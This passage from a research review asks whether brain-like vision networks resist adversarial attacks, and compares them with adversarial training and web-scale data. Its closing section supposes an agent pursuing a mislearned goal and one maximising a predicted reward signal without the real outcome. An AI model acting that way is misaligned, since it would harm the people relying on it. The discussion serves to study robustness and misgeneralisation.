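The most common measure of resemblance is neural predictivity, or how much of the variation in recorded neural responses a network's activity can predict. Researchers compute it in four steps:

1. Show the same images to an animal and to the network.
2. For each recorded neuron *i*, use most of the images to fit a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, $\hat r_i(x)=b_i+\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k(x)$. Here $a_k(x)$ is the activity of unit *k* for image *x*, and $b_i$ and $w_{ik}$ are fitted constants.
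3. Use the sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Correct for the random variability of the responses, then take the average or median over neurons.

A layer usually has far more units than there are images, so an unrestricted fit would match the images used for fitting perfectly and could still fail on others. In the VOneNet paper, Dapello and colleagues used partial least squares regression, which first compresses the units into a few combinations that vary most closely with the neural responses.

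The correction in step 4 is needed because no model can predict noise. Kostousov and colleagues, for example, calculate

$$\text{explained variance}=\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{q_{\text{neuron}}\,q_{\text{model}}}}\right)^2$$

where ρ is the correlation from step 3 and each *q* is a reliability, which is 1 if repeated measurements agree perfectly. If ρ is 0.6, the neuron's reliability is 0.8 and the model's is 1, the explained variance is 45%.

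*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks on such tests. At the time, its overall score was the mean of four scores: how well a network predicted neural responses in V4, how well it predicted those in IT, how closely its object choices matched people's, and how well it predicted when object identity emerges in IT. The platform has since grown to about a hundred benchmarks.

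### The correlation with V1

Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1, made while the monkeys viewed 450 images of natural textures and noise. Networks that better predicted the V1 responses tended to be more accurate under very weak adversarial attacks, including one with an L-infinity size of 1/1020. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. Dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94, so high clean accuracy did not explain the relationship. The correlation was still 0.82 when the attacks were four times as large.

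This correlation is strong, but it does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the other 27, although their training used no neural data, so training for robustness apparently produced their match with V1. A third property could also explain the correlation. Kong and colleagues found that robust networks, like V1 neurons, respond less to very fine stripes, and ignoring fine detail could make a network both better at predicting V1 and more accurate under attack.

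VOneNet was a direct intervention, but its noise greatly increased robustness while hardly changing how well it predicted V1.

In a larger comparison, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested 118 networks from the Brain-Score library against AutoAttack perturbations of L-infinity size up to 1/255. Average neural similarity explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and was not a significant predictor under the stronger ones. But a few individual benchmarks correlated strongly with robustness, including those based on V1 and V2 responses to natural textures. The original V1 result therefore seems real but specific to early vision, and perhaps to textures.

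Hoak and colleagues left out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them, and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated these networks' robustness. An attack's failure to run is weak evidence either way, and the VOneNets' gains against tiny perturbations had remained under attacks that averaged gradients.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Neural predictivity does not penalise a network for features that the brain lacks. Suppose 10 of a layer's 100 units carry signals that IT also carries, and the other 90 respond to fine texture that IT does not respond to. When researchers predict IT activity from the layer, the regression can give those 90 units a weight of zero, so the network could get a perfect score. But the network's own classifier can use all 100 units, so an attack can change its output by altering the activity of the 90 texture units.

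Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested for such extra features by predicting each network unit from IT activity. They had recorded from 288 sites in two macaques that viewed 1,320 images (*Beyond One-Way Mapping*, their 2025 conference abstract). Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained many units that IT activity could not predict. Recording from too few sites could also have caused this, but one monkey's IT predicted another's about equally well in both directions, which makes a real mismatch more likely.

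The network units best predicted from IT also predicted how well people and monkeys could tell objects apart more accurately than the worst-predicted units did. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that the researchers also used 300 drawings, outlines and other renditions of the same objects. Muzellec and Kar say that adversarial robustness influences reverse predictivity, but they do not show that an attack exploits the unpredictable units. An experimenter could test this by removing those units, retraining the classifier on the rest and repeating the attack.

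### Whether monkeys and networks find the same images ambiguous

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used only the part of the population response that distinguishes between categories. For two categories, such as cars and boats, their method works as follows:

1. Reduce the population responses of each observer, whether a monkey or a network, to 25 dimensions.
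2. Find the direction in that space that best separates cars from boats.
3. Measure how far along this direction each image falls. This is its decision variable. Clear examples of a car or boat lie far from the midpoint, and ambiguous ones lie near it.
4. Within each category, correlate the two observers' decision variables.

A high correlation means that the same cars are nearly boats for both observers. Noise in the measurements lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated

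$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between halves of different observers and $r_{\text{self}}$ the typical correlation between halves of the same one. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

The data came from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two monkeys that viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The table gives each group's average correlation with the monkey data.

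| Compared with a monkey | Number tested | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| The other monkey | 1 | 0.57 |
| Networks trained normally on ImageNet | 43 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 9 | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, but no more similar to the monkeys. The value of 0.57 is uncertain because it comes from only two monkeys, but the gap between the monkeys and the networks is large.

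These results seem to conflict with studies of error consistency, in which networks trained on more data agreed better with people. Qian and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to accuracy. If two viewers' accuracies differ by *d*, their error consistency cannot exceed

$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

If a network's accuracy differs from people's by 30 percentage points, their error consistency can be at most 0.45. A network can therefore gain error consistency on difficult images by becoming as accurate as people, even if it does not decide in a more human way.

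### Untrained networks can match the cortex

Untrained networks can also score well on similarity to the brain. SciTechDaily describes a 2025 experiment in which Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner built dozens of untrained networks and compared their responses to images with brain activity in people and other primates. Adding units to transformers and fully connected networks changed little, but similar changes to convolutional networks made their activity more like the brain's, until they rivalled conventional trained networks.

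Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, reports a similar result for human fMRI data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that found random-weight networks that were more similar to the brain than pretrained classifiers were. Training may matter more for later visual areas. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, found that nine different network designs explained IT well after they were trained and then fitted to brain data.

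An untrained network can get a high similarity score even though it can't recognise objects, so a high score does not require the features that a robust classifier needs. The score may partly reflect general properties of convolution, which ordinary fragile networks also have.

### Equally predictive, differently fragile

Two networks can predict neurons equally well and still respond very differently to attacks. Suppose a neuron's response is *u*, and a network's prediction of it is

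$$\hat r=u+0.1\,v$$

where *v* is an unrelated fine-texture feature. If *u* and *v* vary equally across ordinary photographs, *u* accounts for 99% of the variance in the prediction. But if an invisible perturbation can shift *v* by 20 standard deviations, it shifts the prediction by two standard deviations while the neuron's response stays the same. Neural predictivity hardly detects *v*, because *v* matters so little for ordinary images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* makes the related point that researchers often fit and test these predictions on images of the same kind.

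Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such a difference in a monkey in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They used a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and the two predicted IT responses almost equally well. They altered images with each network to drive each recording site to a series of chosen activity levels, then showed the images to the same monkey the next day. The neurons followed the intended levels closely when the images came from the adversarially trained network, but the standard network's images gave much weaker control. The adversarially trained network had strengthened contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard one had mostly changed textures, such as fur.

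This is good evidence that adversarial training can make a network's features more relevant to IT, because the two networks had the same architecture. It does not show that making features more relevant to IT would produce robustness.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compared many more networks, but without new brain recordings. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ResNet-50s to four people's fMRI data from brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. They then measured sensitivity much as Guo and colleagues had, by searching for the image change of L2 size 5 that most altered each predicted response.

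The networks predicted brain activity almost equally well, but their sensitivity to perturbations varied widely, and the adversarially trained ones were much less sensitive. A perturbation computed on one standard network had little effect on the others, while perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty let the perturbations grow until every network's prediction changed by the same amount, the adversarially trained networks also produced recognisable changes, such as making images look more like faces when the goal was to raise the predicted response of the face region. Changes computed on standard networks still looked like noise.

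McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that adversarially trained networks capture the directions in which small image changes affect the brain. The recognisable changes support this, but the transfer result is weaker evidence. The adversarially trained networks all had the same architecture and a similar training procedure, which could explain why they were sensitive to the same changes. The argument also depends on real brain responses barely changing under small perturbations, but Guo and colleagues found that perturbations of size 2.5 to 4 can greatly change the response of a site in monkey IT. An fMRI measurement may be more stable because it averages over many neurons, but nobody has yet shown these images to people in a scanner.

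Robust networks score well on another new measure. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measures how much of one brain's responses a network recovers, relative to how much another brain recovers. Of the training objectives it compares, adversarial training with L2 perturbations scored highest.

### Different images, same response

Model metamers test the opposite failure to an adversarial attack: a large change in the image that leaves the response the same. To make one, researchers choose a photograph *x* and a layer *f* of the network, then search for a different image *x′* that minimises

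$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2$$

If a unit adds two pixel values, the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) are metamers, because both give 4. An image can differ from a photograph in thousands of such ways and still produce nearly the same activity in a network. If the network discards the same information as human vision, people should recognise its metamers as the original object.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied this test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). According to Qian and colleagues' summary, people recognise metamers from robust networks more easily, but robustness itself does not predict how recognisable a network's metamers are. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks do not.

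Adversarial training requires a network to give stable answers within a small distance of each training image, but it doesn't constrain the answers for images further away. It therefore doesn't directly train the network to ignore the same things as people. Reznik and colleagues use this to explain why people and robust classifiers disagreed about the images generated for their study. Across 17 robust networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people at a rate near chance, although higher agreement was possible. In a simulation where human choices followed one of these networks, that network predicted 85.5 to 87.9% of them.

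These tests explain much of the apparent contradiction between studies. Adversarial training can make a network's response to small changes more brain-like without changing which boats it represents as similar to cars, or which very different images it represents as the same.

### More accurate networks became less brain-like

For several years, networks that classified images better also predicted the ventral stream better, which raised hopes that progress in AI would produce good models of the brain. Linsley and others reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that this trend had reversed for IT, which the most accurate ImageNet networks predicted less well. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest in *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (2025) that networks with human or superhuman accuracy rely on different visual features from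 those that primates use. Using their own measure, Qian and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 among the 43 networks trained on ImageNet.

If this trend continues, networks could handle more kinds of unfamiliar images while becoming less like the brain. That sort of robustness would then not require similarity to the brain, although similarity might still help.

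### Better measures and better training

One reply is that the usual measures are too lenient and stricter ones would restore the link between brain-likeness and robustness. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity is at least as close to a brain's as one individual's brain activity is to another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends finding the strictest set of mappings that can convert one animal's responses into another's, then allowing only those mappings between a network and a brain, in both directions. A regression that can give zero weight to 90 of a layer's 100 units might not pass such a test.

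Better measures of how brain-like a network is could reveal a link to robustness that neural predictivity misses, but they could also make that link true by definition. McNeal and Ratan Murty propose using sensitivity to perturbations to judge how brain-like a network is. If researchers adopt that criterion, brain-like networks will be more robust because robustness is part of the score. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure similarity using unperturbed images, or compare networks' responses to perturbations with those of real neurons.

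Changing the training can also bring networks closer to the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* reports that training networks to rely on the visual features people use significantly improved predictions of IT neurons in two monkeys. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a large comparison in which the variety of training images affected similarity more consistently than architecture did. Muzellec's talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that larger networks and training on a single task improved predictions of IT from the networks but worsened predictions of the networks from IT. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both.

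Some changes only trade one kind of similarity for another. Kostousov and colleagues imposed a steeper spectrum on a ResNet-50 and raised reverse predictivity from 12% to 29%. They combined the two directions in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{BPI}=\frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but their figures imply that it fell to about 33%, from a starting value of roughly half or more.

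### What an experiment would have to hold fixed

To show that brain-likeness causes robustness, researchers would have to make otherwise similar networks more or less brain-like and then attack them. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, offer a partial template. They trained a family of vision transformers, separately varying the model, the amount of training and the type of data to see how each affected similarity to the brain. But each of these factors could also affect robustness directly, so a causal test would have to keep all three the same and change only the similarity.

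Several other things would have to stay the same too:

- The amount of noise, since noise during training improves robustness by itself.
- The strength of any added training term. A control network should match a target that is equally hard to learn but does not come from a brain.
- Clean accuracy, because a network that is better at the task will often be better on altered images as well.

Neural regularisation with shuffled recordings as a control comes closest to this design, but shuffled recordings can be easier or harder for a network to match than real ones.

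Reliance on fine detail is harder to control for. If brain-likeness protects a network by making it ignore fine detail, holding that reliance fixed will remove the effect. The experiment therefore needs two comparisons, one to test whether matching the brain improves robustness at all, and another to test whether it still does when the control network relies on the same spatial frequencies.

The researchers should also measure similarity on neurons, animals and images that they did not use in training, and tailor the attacks to each network. Testing several levels of similarity would be more informative than testing two. If robustness rose steadily with similarity to the brain, but not with similarity to the control target, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation across existing networks.

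## Comparison with adversarial training and large-scale data

Engineers need brain-like networks only if they add robustness that existing methods don't provide. The strongest existing methods are adversarial training, which protects against small changes computed to fool a network, and training on very large image collections, which helps with corruptions and changes of style. Researchers have applied both on a much larger scale than any brain-inspired method, and each improves robustness more on the kinds of input it suits, though neither has fully solved the problem it addresses.

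### The leaders on RobustBench

The table gives the most robust network for each dataset and perturbation size on RobustBench, with accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Network | Year | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.2 | 42.7 |
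| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, a normally trained network scores 0% and the network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%. The current leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has about 365 million parameters and was trained on 300 million synthetic images from a generative model, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The leader on the CIFAR-100 list used 50 million synthetic images.

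The ImageNet score comes from Bunzel, who analysed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. The score may be too high because AutoAttack overestimates the benefit of MeanSparse, an operation added after training that removes small fluctuations in a network's activity. When evaluators replaced the operation's gradient with a smooth approximation, the score of a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. Bunzel gives only the AutoAttack score for the ImageNet version, so a stronger attack might lower that score too and put another network in the lead.

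Brain-inspired networks are much less accurate than the leading networks at these perturbation sizes. EVNet, which models the retina and V1, kept 3.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and the noisy wavelet network reached about 21% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both networks were also much smaller than the leading ones, so the difference in method does not explain the whole gap.

RobustBench's rules exclude many brain-inspired networks, but it includes some related ideas. In a k-winners-take-all network, only the most active units in a layer stay on, which resembles competition between neurons. One such network scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack. Two networks of a different kind, trained to gather each class into a compact cluster, scored 0.28% and 0.00%. Ren and colleagues imposed a similar geometry and tested it mainly with a one-step attack, so a stronger attack might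 remove much of their gain.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further adversarial training could go with more computation. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using several image generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to

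$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. Both *B* and *E* depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance.

Training takes about 7,822 *ND* floating-point operations (FLOPs), compared with about 6 *ND* for an ordinary language model. Part of the difference comes from the ten-step attack on every batch, which makes each training step nine times as expensive. For a fixed budget, the law gives the best division between *N* and *D*:

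$$N^*\propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.48},\qquad D^*\propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.52}$$

With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset 3.3 times as large. By this law, earlier work had used computation inefficiently. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million.

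However, scale alone looks like a poor route to human-level robustness. The law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for the current leading model, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

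Better images could help more than additional computation. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the predicted loss is 0.61 with images from one of the best generators and 0.53 with perfect images. Even infinite computation would only lower the loss with that generator's images to 0.56, which is still higher than the loss predicted for perfect images at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked why accuracy should stop at 90%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network,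 because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another category. The rest showed no clear object.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The best network is therefore about 17 percentage points less accurate than people on this test, and a brain-inspired method could in principle close part of that gap.

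The human figures are rough because the raters were a few members of the research team, and the images they saw were designed to fool a network, not people. But the result agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks also change human judgements. As networks improve, a fixed limit on pixel changes becomes a less reliable way to define attacks that leave human judgements unchanged.

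### Adversarial training on a billion images

Twenty-nine of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench used no extra training data, so the leaderboard gives little information about adversarial training on web images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a large vision transformer, adversarially trained on DataComp-1B, beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 percentage points for L-infinity attacks and 14.2 for L2 attacks.

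In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same collection to train ΔCLIP, a version of CLIP. CLIP learns to match images with their captions and can then classify a photograph by choosing the category description that fits it best, without training on ImageNet. Each image used to train ΔCLIP carried a perturbation computed to make it match the wrong caption. The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's original CLIP and with TeCoA, a CLIP that other researchers adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs chosen because an ordinary network mislabelled them. Accuracy is in per cent, and attacks have L-infinity size 4/255.

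| Test | OpenAI CLIP | TeCoA | ΔCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, clean | 76.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet, attacked | 0 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-R, clean | 89.1 | 74.4 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-R, attacked | 0 | 41.9 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-A, clean | 77.5 | 19.8 | 46.1 |

ΔCLIP scores well on changed styles and is also robust to attack, a combination that adversarial training on ImageNet alone had not achieved. But it is larger than the other two models, and its training data differ from OpenAI's, so the gains do not come from adversarial training alone. Wang and colleagues describe the loss in clean performance as small or absent, but ΔCLIP scored 31 points below OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A.

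### What large datasets do without attacks

With web-scale training alone, the original CLIP labels 89% of the ImageNet-R renditions correctly, compared with about 36% for ResNet-50, but it has no robustness to an attack of size 4/255.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Despite the title, none of their tests used gradients. They included ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, random colour changes, pasted objects and semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture. The researchers measured the share of correctly labelled images that became wrong after the change, averaged over six groups of tests, and fitted

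$$\text{failure rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

By this formula, increasing the training set from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the failure rate from about 36% to 23%. Lowering it by another ten points would take about 1,500 times as many images. This modest benefit is partly due to model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a reduction of about 13 points.

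The choice of images mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the changed images. It learned without labels from a curated collection. Two SigLIP models did almost as well, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts for the size of their datasets, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of captions and images collected from the web.

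### Are the test images still unfamiliar?

Billions of web images probably include examples of most of the changes in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, so these benchmarks may no longer be out-of-distribution for a model trained at that scale, as with the network pretrained on Instagram pictures. CLIP's results fit this argument, since it does very well on renditions, which are common online, but fails completely on adversarial perturbations, which are uncommon there. The comparison isn't decisive, because adversarial perturbations, unlike drawings, are optimized to be the worst case for the model.

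A stricter test would be to remove every drawing from the training set, retrain the model and measure how much its accuracy on drawings falls. The LAION-C benchmark instead uses invented distortions that web images are unlikely to contain.

Robustness learned through training can be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks then coped with patterns of new shapes but not new colours. Six people were more than 93% accurate at every overlay strength tested, while most of the models they were compared with often became much less accurate even at the weakest.

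For many products, it hardly matters whether a system handles a condition because it is robust to unfamiliar inputs or because it has trained on that condition. A driving system that has trained on enough snowstorms, for example, can drive in snow without being robust to unfamiliar weather. The difference matters in conditions that nobody thought to include in the training data.

Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on foggy images. In an example published with RobustBench, Croce and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog. The standard network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by an amount that varies with the task. Compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, Bunzel found an average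 loss of 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 at L2 size 0.5 and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

### The methods side by side

| | Brain-inspired methods | Adversarial training | Very large datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Very small attacks, noise, some kinds of blur | Attacks similar to those in training | Common corruptions and changed styles |
| Clean accuracy | Usually a few points lower | Lower, by 8.5 points on average for ImageNet | Usually higher |
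| Training cost | Low for front ends and noise, but neural regularisation needs recordings | Often 5 to 10 times that of normal training | Very high, but one model serves many tasks |
| Largest training set | About 1.5 million photographs | About a billion images | 22 billion images |
| Strength of evaluation | Uneven, with few independent adaptive attacks | AutoAttack, plus stronger attacks on some models | Standard test sets that may resemble the training data |

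Mineault and colleagues criticize studies using neural data for relying mostly on undefended baselines. This criticism applies less to some other brain-inspired work. The studies of VOneNet, EVNet and R-Blur each included an adversarially trained network. These networks resisted attacks better than the brain-inspired models, though only slightly better than VOneNet.

However, these baselines were weak by current standards. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the VOneNet study had a clean accuracy of 62.4%, while RobustBench's ImageNet models from 2024 average 77.4%, partly because they use better architectures. On the other hand, the comparisons did not equalise training compute, which puts methods that need less of it at a disadvantage. Researchers could have trained a much larger VOneNet with the compute that adversarial training requires.

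Researchers can test whether copying the brain adds anything by combining it with an ordinary method. The results so far are mixed. Adding CNN-F's feedback to adversarial training brought a gain, but a better attack might remove it. Adding representation matching to adversarial training helped very little in a simulation. Adding EVNet's front end to PRIME's data augmentation hardly changed accuracy on corrupted images but more than doubled average accuracy under attack.

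The EVNet result is the strongest evidence for the brain-inspired approach, because the method added some protection against attacks while keeping the gain on corruptions, and it did not require computing attacks during training. However, it reduced clean accuracy by four points. None of the three experiments started from a network that performs nearly as well as the current best, so they do not show whether such a network would also benefit.

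### Beyond image recognition

Outside vision, the clearest brain-inspired result comes from Dapello and colleagues, who found that internal noise made a word-recognition network almost as robust to small changes in sound as adversarial training did. They tested only very quiet perturbations. Different accents, overlapping voices and poor telephone lines are more common problems, and a network that resists tiny computed changes may not handle them.

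Adversarial training has been taken further than brain-like methods. Wang and colleagues extended their defence to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. They perturbed each training image to make the model predict the wrong next word, then trained it to predict the right one. With ΔCLIP as the visual part of the model, this training improved robustness over earlier defences by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering. The training failed when they started from ordinary CLIP. Attacks on the finished model sometimes produced visible writing in the image, another case where an attack on a robust model created something people can recognise.

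Text needs a different kind of attack, because a word cannot be changed by 4/255 as a pixel value can. An attacker can use gradients to choose which pieces of text to replace, and repeat the search many times. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training against such attacks for text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. The goal was to reduce the success rate of an attack with 128 search steps to below 10%.

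On spam detection, larger models reached this goal with less defence computation relative to their original training. On film reviews, the estimated exponent of 0.35 implies that a model with ten times the original training computation needs about 2.2 times as much for defence. The uncertainty is wide, and results on a third task were inconclusive. Models trained against random text did not reach the goal at any size. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, and in which, at a fixed model size, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

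Of the brain-inspired methods, noise, feedback and neural regularisation have equivalents in language models, but Gabor filters and foveation have no obvious ones. Researchers could train a speech or language model to match brain recordings from people listening or reading. To test whether this made the model more robust, they would have to compare it with one trained on shuffled recordings, using altered inputs such as noisy speech, unfamiliar dialects or hostile prompts. Better prediction of brain activity, or better scores on ordinary language tasks, would not show that the model was more robust.

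### Robust perception and robust goals

An agent chooses actions as well as classifies inputs, so correct perception is not enough to make it robust. For example, a warehouse robot trained to remove damaged boxes may learn to remove boxes with red labels if every damaged box in training had one. In a new warehouse where red labels mark fragile goods, it could then throw away intact goods even if it saw every label, box and dent correctly.

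A system that warns of unfamiliar inputs might not help either, because the boxes and labels both look familiar. A tester would have to separate the two cues to find the fault, for example by showing the robot an undamaged box with a red label. Robust vision is still useful, because a robot with the right aim can fail if it mistakes a shadow for a dent.

Copying the brain's responses to good and bad outcomes would not automatically give an agent the right aim. An agent that tried to maximise a predicted brain response that signals a good outcome might find inputs that produce a very strong response without the outcome, much as Guo and colleagues' altered pictures overdrove sites in a monkey's IT.
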